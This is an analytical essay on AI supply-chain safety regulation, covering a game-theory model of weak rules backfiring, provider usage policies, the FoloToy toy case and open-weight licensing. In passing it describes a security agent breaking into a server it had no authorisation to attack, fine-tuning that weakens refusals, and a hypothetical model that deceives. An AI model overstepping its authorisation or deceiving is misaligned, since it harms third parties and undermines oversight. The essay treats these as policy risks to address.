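If the law makes an application developer responsible for the safety of its product, the model provider may conclude that it can do less. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) used game theory to work out when that would happen, and found that a weak rule on application developers alone can make the finished product less safe than having no rule would.

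In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food safety. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient and their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might check less, knowing the restaurants would do it.

### The order of play

The model has two players, a model provider (the paper's "generalist") and an application developer (the "domain specialist"). Together they build a product whose performance and safety are each measured by a number. Safety work is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as adding filters or training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests.

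1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the provider's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The provider builds a model with performance α₀ and safety β₀, or stays out.
3. The application developer raises these to α₁ and β₁, or stays out. It can't lower either of them.
4. The product earns revenue r. The provider gets a share δ and the application developer gets the rest.

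If either firm stays out, both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

Provider: δ · r(α₁, β₁) − φ₀(α₀, β₀)

Application developer: (1 − δ) · r(α₁, β₁) − φ₁(α₁, β₁; α₀, β₀)

Here φ₀ is what the provider spends, and φ₁ is what the application developer spends to turn the provider's model into the finished product. Each firm maximises its own profit, and the provider anticipates the application developer's response. Penalties are strict enough that each firm meets any safety floor that applies to it.

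### A worked example

A simplified game that models only a product's safety, not its performance, is enough to show how a rule can backfire, but it can't show whether a rule makes products less useful. The formulas come from an earlier draft, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

Suppose the provider raises safety to β₀ and the application developer then raises it to β₁. Suppose also that revenue equals β₁, the firms split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. The provider then earns 0.5β₁ − β₀², and the application developer earns 0.5β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

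With no rule, each firm gets half of the extra revenue from any safety it adds. The marginal cost of adding safety is 2x for a firm that has already added x, so each firm stops at x = 0.25, where 2x = 0.5. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.45 on the application developer alone, which is below the product's current safety level of 0.50. The provider knows that the product will reach 0.45 even if it adds nothing, so it adds nothing. The application developer must then add the whole 0.45, at a cost of 0.2025. Its share of the revenue is 0.225, so it keeps 0.0225 and stays in business. The provider earns 0.225 for no work, more than before, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

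The provider free-rides on the application developer's legal duty at any floor between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the provider would lose more in revenue than it saved by doing nothing.

A floor of 0.60 raises safety but leaves the application developer with about zero profit. The provider adds about 0.05, just enough to keep the developer from giving up.

| Floor | Provider adds | Application developer adds | Final safety | Provider earns | Application developer earns |
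|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 on the application developer | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.60 on the application developer | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | about 0 |
| 0.35 on the provider | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1775 | 0.2375 |
| 0.35 on the provider, 0.70 on the final product | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 0.50 on the provider, 1.00 on the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

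With floors on both firms, the product is safer and both firms earn more than they would with no rule. They could not achieve this by promising each other to add 0.35. Once the provider had done its part, the application developer could earn 0.2375 instead of 0.2275 by adding only 0.25. The provider would then earn 0.1775, less than if it had made no promise, so it wouldn't keep its side either. The rule works as a commitment device because each firm can do more when it knows that the other must too.

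Combined with the floor of 0.45, a floor on the provider would prevent the loss only if it were about 0.19 or higher. With a floor of 0.10, the provider would do the minimum and still earn 0.215. Extending frontier commitments to application developers could run into the same problem, because providers' existing duties may be too weak to stop them from free-riding on the new rules, or may concern the wrong risks.

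### When rules backfire in general

Laufer and colleagues call a rule weak if its floor is at or below the safety level that the firms would reach without it. Only weak rules can backfire. Regulators can't observe what firms would have done without a rule, and a regulator that writes existing good practice into law could easily set a weak one.

The published theorem covers games with both performance and safety in which costs are quadratic, as in the example. Each firm has a cost of performance work c_αα, a cost of safety work c_ββ, and an interaction c_αβ, which is positive if one kind of work makes the other more expensive. The revenue from each quality is r_α and r_β. Some weak floor on the application developer alone will backfire if, for both firms,

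c_αβ < min(√(c_αα · c_ββ), c_αα · r_β / r_α, c_ββ · r_α / r_β).

The condition is that the two kinds of work must not interfere with each other so much that a firm would do only one of them. It always holds when their costs are independent or when doing one lowers the cost of the other.

A safety rule on the provider alone does not backfire, because it does not require any other firm to add safety that the provider could rely on instead of its own. In the worked example, the application developer adds 0.25 however safe the provider's model is, so a provider floor of 0.35 raises total safety to 0.60. But a floor above about 0.68 would make the provider lose money and leave the market.

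Floors on both firms can benefit both under a similar condition, but the interaction must also not be strongly negative. If performance and safety work already help each other a great deal, the market may reward them enough that forcing more of both does not raise profits. The theorem guarantees the benefit only for floors slightly above the levels the firms would choose anyway.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind providers, so they can't backfire in this way even if they are weak. The laws might still have political effects that the model leaves out. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers whether a weak law makes stronger ones more likely or persuades people that enough has been done, and finds the evidence unclear.

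### The simulations

Laufer and colleagues also solved a game with two qualities, performance and safety, for 105,651 combinations of floors. They assumed that the two qualities were equally valuable, that their costs were independent, and that the firms split revenue equally. Some combinations made the product less safe than it would be with no rule, others raised both firms' profits, and the strictest drove the firms out of the market.

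They then asked whether firms could avoid the problem by bargaining over their shares of the revenue once they knew the rule. This took another 49,686 games, with the provider's share ranging from 1% to 99%. The firms chose the split that maximised the sum of their profits, the product of their profits, or the smaller profit. The rule backfired under all three methods, but only for a narrow range of floors and with modest losses of safety. Mutual benefit occurred over a wider range.

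The provider's revenue share also affects how easily a rule backfires. In the worked example, if the provider received a quarter of the revenue instead of half, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.50 would reduce safety.

Simulating many games shows in detail how the model behaves, but it adds no evidence about real companies. Laufer and colleagues present their findings as proof that such effects can exist and do not estimate how common they are.

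### How the provider gets paid

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) addresses this question most directly. It models one provider and several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider does its safety training first and then bargains with each company over a fee. The companies add their own safety training and compete for customers. Only the companies pay directly for accidents.

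In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum safety standard for the downstream companies changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' earlier model to that model's simplified costs and its lack of downstream competition and explicit bargaining. The timing of payment seems especially important. In Tsoy's model, a provider that neglects safety before bargaining gets a lower fee, because its AI model is worth less to customers who must do more of the safety work themselves. In the earlier model, the provider receives the same share of revenue whoever did the safety work.

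Changing the payment in the worked example has the same result. Suppose the firms agree on a flat fee after the provider has done its work, and split the remaining gains equally. The application developer then keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 0.50. The provider still adds 0.25, because a safer model earns it a higher fee. Final safety is 0.75, and a floor of 0.45 has no effect.

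Real payments don't quite match either model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes providers that charge for fine-tuning by the amount of data and for running the model by the amount of use. A firm as small as the maker of the hiring tool probably pays a listed price. That price won't fall if the provider neglects safety in hiring, which leaves the provider room to free-ride. A large customer, however, can negotiate a discount or demand particular safeguards.

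If the two firms could check each other's work, they could write the safety floors into their own contract. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a contract that goes beyond revenue-sharing might do what regulation does in their model. The case for a regulator therefore depends partly on how hard it is for firms to verify and enforce each other's safety promises.

Tsoy still finds reasons to regulate providers. Safety work on the underlying model benefits every company that uses it. Together, these companies might be willing to pay for more of it, but because each bargains alone, the provider may do too little. Requiring more from the provider can lead the companies to cut their own safety training, though total safety never falls. Strict rules for either the provider or the companies reduce profits and could slow adoption. Tsoy's analysis assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic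 risks, so it offers little insight into the harms that frontier commitments address.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

A weak rule can reduce safety only if the firms were already providing some without it. In the model, they do so because safer products earn more. If buyers paid only for performance, the firms would add no safety, so a minimum safety requirement could not reduce it.

Buyers do not always pay for safety. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage from its safety campaign. AI products are also hard to judge. Qian and colleagues give the example of DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but could not live up to the claim. In their model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers and raise the provider's profits, but they lower the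 application developers' profits.

The backfiring result therefore applies better to ordinary harm than to severe harm. Employers have a reason to pay for a hiring tool that doesn't discriminate, because they could be sued if it does. The security company's customers have less reason to pay to protect other people's networks from its agent. Providers still work on catastrophic risks, but probably not mainly because customers pay them to. If they do it out of conviction or to protect their reputation, a new duty on their customers might not make them stop.

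### Whether one firm can do the other's work

In the model, safety is a single number, so the application developer can make up for anything the provider leaves out. Laufer's own example in Fast Company Middle East suggests that real developers can't always do this. A company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes can test it on clinical cases and have people review the output, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying AI model.

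When only the provider can fix a problem, the effect of a minimum safety standard depends on what the regulator measures. Suppose only the provider can remove a model's tendency to deceive. If the regulator tested finished products for deception, no application developer could comply until the provider fixed the model, and the provider would have to do so to keep its customers. If the regulator tested only output filters and human review, a product could pass while the provider did nothing about deception. If a product's score covered several kinds of safety, it could rise while the product's most serious danger grew.

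LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) gives the common advice that rules work better the more precisely policymakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. Laufer replies that policymakers who look for a single best-placed actor overlook how the others will respond. The advice is sound where one firm controls the harm, as when a security agent attempts break-ins without anyone's approval. The advice is less useful for a discriminatory hiring tool, where the fault may lie in the model, the fine-tuning, or both.

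### When later work undoes earlier work

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the application developer can only add safety, but real fine-tuning often weakens a provider's safeguards. They acknowledged this in a June 2025 draft and left it for later research.

If fine-tuning destroyed half of the provider's safety work in the worked example, the provider would have less reason to do any. With no rule, it would add 0.125, and final safety would be about 0.31. Only floors between about 0.28 and 0.31 would backfire, because the provider would have little safety work to withdraw. A floor of 0.35 on the provider alone would raise safety to only 0.425, compared with 0.60 in the original example. The case for testing the finished product therefore gets stronger as fine-tuning does more damage.

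### More than one provider or market

A second provider could discourage free-riding. Under the floor of 0.45, the application developer earns 0.0225 with a provider that adds nothing, but would earn 0.1875 with a rival that added 0.25 on the same terms. The developer would switch if it could tell the two providers apart. Laufer and colleagues think healthy competition could plausibly help in this way, though they haven't modelled it. They also suggest that providers might specialise, with some serving fields that demand safety and leaving the rest to others. The Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe* reports that competition to build more powerful models may instead reduce safety.

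Most sector rules cover only one of a provider's many markets, which limits what the provider can gain by free-riding. If the worked example had ten equally large markets, all using the same model, the provider would earn revenue from all ten, so with no rule it would add 2.5 and each product would reach 2.75. A floor in one market would backfire only if it were set between 2.625 and 2.75, and the provider would then cut its own work by a tenth, to 2.25. A hiring law is therefore unlikely to make a provider abandon safety in general. However, safety would fall more in the nine markets without a floor, to 2.50 in each, than in the regulated one.

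Firms at the same point in the chain can also free-ride on one another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that when one deployer checks AI output carefully, it creates tools and precedents that others can use. A deployer will check too little if weak liability lets it pay for only part of the damage from failures.

### Evidence that would test the model

Laufer and colleagues offer two comparisons from other industries, one of which is online services in the 1990s. American courts held Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe, which did not moderate, was not held liable. Congress passed Section 230 partly out of worry that such rulings would discourage moderation. The rule was badly designed, but the mechanism differs from the one discussed here because the law penalised a firm for its own safety work.

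The other comparison, with delivery and ride-hailing companies, is closer. Amazon has denied liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors, even though journalists found that its policies had put the contractors under pressure. In California, ride-hailing and delivery platforms spent record sums to pass Proposition 22, which gives drivers modest minimum benefits but classifies them as contractors. In both cases large firms pushed responsibility onto smaller partners, but neither case shows that safety fell after a weak rule came into force.

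A direct test would need a rule that binds application developers in one field and leaves their providers free. The EU's AI Act is a poor candidate because it places duties on both. Researchers could put the same questions to successive models without any added safeguards, and compare the regulated field with similar unregulated ones before and after the rule. If the model of Laufer and colleagues is right and the rule is weak, the provider's safeguards should get worse or improve more slowly, and finished products should cluster just above the legal minimum. Safeguards can weaken for many other reasons, but the clustering would help to link the change to the rule, because in the model a rule backfires only when application developers do no more than it requires. Contracts and prices would help to distinguish this model from Tsoy's, in which a provider that does less safety work must accept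 a lower fee.

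## Rules that model providers pass down to their customers

A model provider can impose duties on application developers without any new law, because they need its model. It sets conditions for access and can cut off customers who break them. If such contracts worked well, they could do much of what Laufer and colleagues want from a regulator. But they can only work if the provider finds out when a customer breaks a rule, and if the customer can't easily switch to a new account or another company's model.

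### Usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both forbid some uses altogether, such as developing biological weapons, and allow others on conditions. The current version of OpenAI's policy took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

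OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their models to be used in hiring, on conditions. OpenAI forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and its list of sensitive areas includes employment. Under Anthropic's stricter rules, a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation. Under either policy, an employer could use a hiring tool to rank applicants, but couldn't let it reject the bottom half by itself.

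Providers can change these duties quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited its high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses, so the requirements might not have applied to a hiring tool sold to employers. The current version covers everyone who relies on Claude for a high-risk recommendation. Anthropic could make this change without legislation or negotiation with each customer.

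### Flow-down clauses and suspension

Anthropic says its usage policy covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". But an employer that buys a hiring tool built on Claude may never have dealt with Anthropic or seen the policy, and a contract probably can't bind someone who never agreed to it. Providers therefore use flow-down clauses, which require a customer to impose the same rule on its own customers.

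Anthropic's *Vertex commercial terms* (2024), written for customers who get Claude through Google's cloud, make the usage policy part of the contract and add that the customer "must use reasonable efforts to ensure the same of its customers". A developer could probably meet this modest standard by copying the rule into its own contracts and acting on complaints, even if some of its customers broke the rule. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, for schools, are stricter on paper: "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance" with those terms.

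The threat of suspension gives developers a reason to take the clause seriously. Under a version of Anthropic's terms recorded by ConductAtlas, the company may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking the rules. The hiring firm could lose access to the model because of one careless employer. If one of the security company's fifty customers misused its agent, a suspension would also cut off the other forty-nine, who did nothing wrong. Anthropic can instead warn a customer or restrict its use. OpenAI lets customers appeal to the company itself.

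Companies that host models also pass on rules, though not always the latest versions. Databricks, a cloud company, has posted a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* among its customer documents. That copy dates from 7 November 2025 and forbids automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. OpenAI's current wording covers "actions", including transactions and submissions, which matters for AI agents.

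### Vetting and monitoring

OpenAI once checked applications before their release. Its policy changelog lists detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and a process called "App Review" a year later. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

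The November 2026 policy requires OpenAI's approval for uses in national security, law enforcement and intelligence, and for any "model-access intermediary", meaning a service through which others reach its models directly. A firm that only builds OpenAI's models into a product does not need approval as an intermediary, so neither the hiring firm nor the security company would have to apply.

In March 2026 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested how much providers ask of new developers. Landymore reported in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on three platforms,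 in under 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the platforms as Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's. Anthropic's question didn't prevent the test, but it would at least have left a record of who said they were making products for children.

Anthropic vets some security work more closely. Its real-time safeguards may block requests for help with hacking, and customers with a legitimate need can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards. This seems a better use of effort than questioning every new customer, because only firms that want a dangerous ability have to apply, and they have a reason to explain themselves since they can't get it otherwise.

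After a customer has access, the provider can monitor its traffic. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team for this, and OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspicious content, to help protect minors. Monitoring works best when the text itself breaks a rule, as a request for a nerve agent recipe would. It works badly for the rule on hiring, because a recruiter would review the ranking after the model replied, and the provider's records wouldn't show whether that happened.

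### Limits on modification

Providers can also restrict how customers change a model. If a provider offers fine-tuning only on its own machines, it can inspect the training data and refuse some of it. That would stop a customer from training the model on openly harmful material. But inspection would not have caught the harmless examples that weakened refusals in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. The provider would have to test the model again after fine-tuning to detect that effect.

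Both companies also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". The reason is sound, but OpenAI's ban covers only models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". A specialised model that didn't compete with OpenAI might also lack the safeguards, so the ban looks designed at least partly to protect OpenAI's business. Anthropic forbids using outputs to train any AI model without its permission.

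Lawmakers could require providers to impose limits like these. Williams and colleagues warn that if the law did nothing else, a regulator might be unable to intervene directly when a provider's measures failed. It could fine the provider but would have no power over the firm whose product was causing the trouble.

### Safety margins

The provider cannot prevent or detect some changes, but it can allow for them by leaving a safety margin when deciding how strong a model's safeguards should be.

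Suppose a provider has decided that any model able to complete half of a set of difficult hacking tasks needs much stronger safeguards. Its new model completes 35% in the provider's own tests, but the provider expects that customers' scaffolds and longer running times could add another 20 percentage points. Since that would bring the model to 55%, the provider should add the safeguards before release, even though the model hasn't reached the threshold in any test.

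A margin covers developers the provider has never heard of, and it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But scaffolds keep improving after a model's release, so a margin of 20 points may be too small a year later. The margin also affects every customer. The hiring firm's model might refuse more requests because of what security companies could build.

The provider could use a smaller margin for vetted customers who promise by contract to have a person approve each attempted break-in, but it would need a way to check that a person actually approved each one.

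### One rule from provider to deployer

Anthropic forbids customers from looking for or exploiting weaknesses in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". It explicitly permits testing that the owner has authorised. OpenAI bans the "breach of another's system or property" and doesn't mention authorised tests in its policy, though it can grant exceptions case by case.

Suppose the security company now gets Claude through Google's cloud, under the 2024 terms, instead of directly from Anthropic. A shipping firm orders a test and supplies a list of network addresses, one of which is out of date and now belongs to a neighbouring business. The agent works through the list and breaks into that business's server.

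| Party | Its contracts | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the provider | With Google and the security company | How much the security company uses the model, but not the content | Suspend the security company |
| Google, the host | With Anthropic and the security company | Possibly the agent's traffic, depending on its own terms | Close the security company's cloud account |
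| Security company, the application developer | With Anthropic, Google and the shipping firm | Every step the agent takes | Stop the agent, check the addresses or drop the customer |
| Shipping firm, the deployer | With the security company | The list of addresses and the results of the test | Correct the list or call off the test |
| Neighbouring business | None that covers the test | The break-in, if it notices | Complain, call the police or sue |

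Anthropic wrote the rule but would see only that the customer's usage was high, because the 2024 terms give it usage data and exclude customers' content. If the security company dealt with Anthropic directly, Anthropic could monitor the agent's requests. It still wouldn't know who owned the server, and authorised and unauthorised attacks can look identical in the traffic.

The shipping firm is best placed to know which addresses are its own, but it has no contract with Anthropic and may never have read the rule. To comply with a flow-down clause, the security company would probably add a line to its terms in which the shipping firm confirms that it has the right to order the test. The shipping firm would sign in good faith, but its signature would not stop the agent from attacking the neighbour.

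The security company can better enforce the rule by checking that the customer controls each address before the agent attacks it. For example, it could ask the customer to place a specified file on the server there, which only someone who controls the server can do. The shipping firm would be unable to do this at the out-of-date address, so the agent would not attack it. Anthropic could make such a check a condition of adjusted safeguards, which would do far more good than repeating the general rule in another contract.

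### The FoloToy case

FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), the yearly toy safety report from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, found that Kumma would discuss sexual fetishes in detail and explain where to find knives, pills and matches.

OpenAI then suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy withdrew all its AI toys and began an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). OpenAI had replaced its pre-release checks with monitoring, but it acted against FoloToy only after a consumer group had bought the toy and talked to it.

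Soon after the suspension, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, the news agency AFP reported. FoloToy resumed sales after an audit of about a week. *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found that the web page where customers choose Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. Neither FoloToy nor OpenAI answered when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

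Four months later, FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it didn't have, or it may have gotten access through an account under another name, as Landymore suggested, or through a reseller. Anthropic's policy forbids using a different account to get around a ban, but a provider that asks for only an email address and a credit card will have trouble enforcing such a rule.

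OpenAI could not have fixed every problem with Kumma, because customers could choose a Mistral model for the bear instead. In tests with that model, the bear told researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. FoloToy points out that its toys don't rely on any single supplier of language models, so losing one provider is only an inconvenience for a company like this.

Kumma improved. In PIRG's tests of November 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A plastic bunny made by Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review". It is hard to know how much OpenAI contributed to Kumma's improvement, because FoloToy had also suffered bad publicity, stopped selling its toys for a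 time, added new filters and changed its models, all within a few weeks.

OpenAI can also find it hard to tell whether it supplies a particular product. In December 2025 it was still checking whether another toy maker was sending traffic through its interface, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. If OpenAI had kept its register of applications, it might have been able to look this up. Its usage policies list the penalties for breaking the rules, but not how many developers it has suspended or how it caught them, so outsiders can't tell whether FoloToy's case was typical.

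A retailer's ban is harder to evade by changing models, because it applies to a product whatever model it uses. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reported that Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, according to the campaign group Fairplay, and now required brands selling AI toys to get approval first. Such a ban is also blunt, as the removed toys included some from Miko, which said that PIRG's latest report had credited it with the most consistent safeguards.

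### Open-weight models

The provider of an open-weight model can't withdraw access, so it has to attach its usage policy to the model, usually through the licence, which sets out what others may do with their copies.

Most open-weight models come without usage rules. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all of them (99.6%) had a model card, and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had a usage policy mentioned in the card or licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use, covered 61.4% of the models. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

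Where usage rules did exist, they mostly came in custom licences written by the provider, such as Meta's licence for Llama. These accounted for 17.8% of the sample. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate usage policy. Alibaba has also published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither their model cards nor their licences refer to it, so a developer could read everything that came with Qwen without learning that Alibaba prohibits some uses.

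Even a developer who knows about a separate policy may not be bound by it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and change the model, doesn't require users to accept further terms, and contains a complete list of conditions for redistribution. That leaves little room for a separate list of banned uses. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author and so may not protect a model's parameters, though no court has settled the question.

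Usage rules can get lost when a model passes from one firm to another. Suppose the hiring firm downloads a Llama model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result without a usage policy. Another firm builds a product on that version without ever seeing Meta's rules, and may not even know the model came from Meta. It could break the rules unintentionally, and Meta would have no record of either firm's product.

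The same paper proposes three linked documents to deal with these problems. A safety card would name the earlier models and training data that shaped the model and describe how it behaved in realistic attempts at misuse. A standard template would make usage policies more alike. A new licence, adapted from Apache 2.0, would attach the usage policy, replace the usual copyright notice with the model card, and state whether others may use the model's outputs for training. Developers would then find the permission and the restrictions in the same document.

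The paper concedes that lawsuits would be slow and difficult, so it relies heavily on the hubs. They could make developers acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, give well-documented models more prominence, let users report misuse, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures would probably help firms that want to follow the rules but don't know them. They would do little to stop someone determined to misuse a model, because removing it from Hugging Face doesn't delete the copies people already have.

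Providers may also have a reason to refuse the new licence. The EU's AI Act generally exempts providers that release models under a free and open-source licence from having to give documentation to firms that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. But the standard definition of open source forbids restrictions on fields of use. A provider that attached a list of banned uses might therefore lose the exemption and take on more paperwork than a competitor that attached none.

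For severe risks, the provider's decision before release matters more than any licence. A provider that hosts its model can start with a modest safety margin and tighten its rules when customers find new ways to use it. A provider of open-weight models can't reverse a release, so it has to account beforehand for everything that people may later do to the model.

### Whether a few companies should write the rules

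Usage policies let a few companies decide what thousands of others may build. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* summarises a 2024 study of these policies, in which Klyman found that prohibited uses differed substantially between providers and that enforcement lacked transparency. He argued that private companies should restrict conduct this way only when the rules are clear, predictable and proportionate, and society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong.

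Breaking into other people's computers is a crime almost everywhere, so the ban on it easily meets Klyman's test. There is less agreement on other rules. OpenAI bans real-money gambling and political campaigning, both of which are legal in many countries. Anthropic's general prohibitions don't mention gambling, but they forbid sexually explicit content, even between adults. A developer whom one company turns away can often go to the other. That limits each company's power over developers, but it also weakens any safety rule that only one of them has adopted.

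The rules can also move responsibility onto people who are less able to bear it. Under Anthropic's policy, the qualified person who reviews a recommendation "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. In the hiring example, that person might be a recruiter who has two hundred rankings to review and cannot inspect the model. OpenAI has likewise made AI toy companies responsible for keeping children safe. R.J. Cross of PIRG objects that AI companies are leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties and walking away". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that lawyers have noticed a similar pattern in the disclaimers that providers attach to legal and medical advice.

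Some of this responsibility belongs with the customer. A toy maker knows that its users are children, and an employer decides whether to follow a ranking. The objection is much stronger when a provider gives customers duties they can't carry out. The recruiter can check whether a rejected applicant had the right qualifications, but only the hiring firm or the provider could test whether the model marks down a certain kind of name across ten thousand applications.

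The best argument for leaving these rules to providers is that they can act quickly and on all their customers at once. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the same month PIRG published its findings. California's four-year moratorium on certain AI toys starts on 1 January 2027, and New York's five-year one starts on 22 February, according to Giella. Both start more than a year after the first report on Kumma. If a model turned out to help people build weapons, a year's delay could be disastrous. The provider of a hosted model could change its safeguards for every customer the same day.

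Providers can act quickly, which is a good reason to let them suspend customers, but it doesn't justify leaving them to judge their own decisions. A law could allow immediate suspensions and still require providers to give reasons, offer an independent appeal and publish how many developers they had suspended. It could also require providers to verify who their customers are, so that a suspended developer couldn't return with a new email address. Providers could do all of this voluntarily, but a company that did so alone would inconvenience its own customers while its competitors continued to accept customers without verifying them.

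## When the law binds application developers directly

A provider's contract binds only the firms that use its model, and only the provider can enforce it. A statute can bind every application developer that sells in a country, including those that build on open-weight models. Williams and colleagues set out three options for governments worried about how these firms modify models: regulate the application developers themselves, require model providers to limit and prepare for later changes, or add no new rules but clarify how negligence law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

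Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on providers, and regulate developers only if modified models still caused enough harm. The guidance would advise developers to modify only models whose providers publish a usage policy and technical documentation and accept incident reports. A small firm could point to this advice when asking a provider for information, but a firm that ignored it would face no penalty. Providers could also get around some of their duties. A provider barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data, unless the law held whoever controlled the work responsible.

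Waiting for harm suits hiring tools, but a regulator of security agents would have to act on test results and near misses instead.

### Which developers to cover

Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a developer only if two conditions are met. The developer's changes must have created an unacceptable risk or raised an existing one to an unacceptable level, or be sufficiently likely to have done so. Duties on the developer must also meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what duties on the provider achieve. The security company seems to meet both conditions, because it lets the model attack networks unsupervised and only it can check each target beforehand. The hiring firm probably doesn't meet the first condition.

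Firms need to know in advance whether a law covers them, so Williams and colleagues also list more specific criteria. They want a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure and hard to game, and doesn't cover too many firms. The table applies several of their candidate criteria to the two examples.

| Criterion | Main strength | Main weakness | Hiring firm | Security company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
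| Number of employees or revenue | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk | Not covered | Depends on its size |
| Control over the model's parameters | Covers firms better able to fix problems | Misses changes made through a provider's interface | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Any fine-tuning | Easy to measure | Covers harmless changes and misses scaffolds | Covered | Not covered |
| Computing power used for the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, and firms can stop just below the limit | Not covered | Not covered |
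| Large gain in ability | Good guide to some risks | Someone must test the modified model | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Large rise in the cost of running the model | Good guide to some risks | Misses changes that add no running cost | Not covered | Probably covered |
| The provider's safety case no longer holds | Closely tied to risk | Someone must test the modified model | Covered if refusals have weakened | Covered if the provider assumed human approval |

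A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Most criteria that a regulator could check from a form would not cover the security company. The criteria most likely to cover it depend on testing or measuring the product after the company has built it.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining several criteria in three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the original model? If it doesn't, the developer is exempt.
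2. Has the developer knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, the law covers it.
3. Does the developer have other reasons to believe that the risk may now be unacceptable? These could include a warning from the provider, much greater ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing power. The limit on computing power might start at a tenth of the amount that brings an original model under regulation.

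A developer covered by the second or third question would register with the authorities and describe the change and its plans. It would then have to show either that the change hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that the developer had dealt with the risk, for example by restricting where the model could run.

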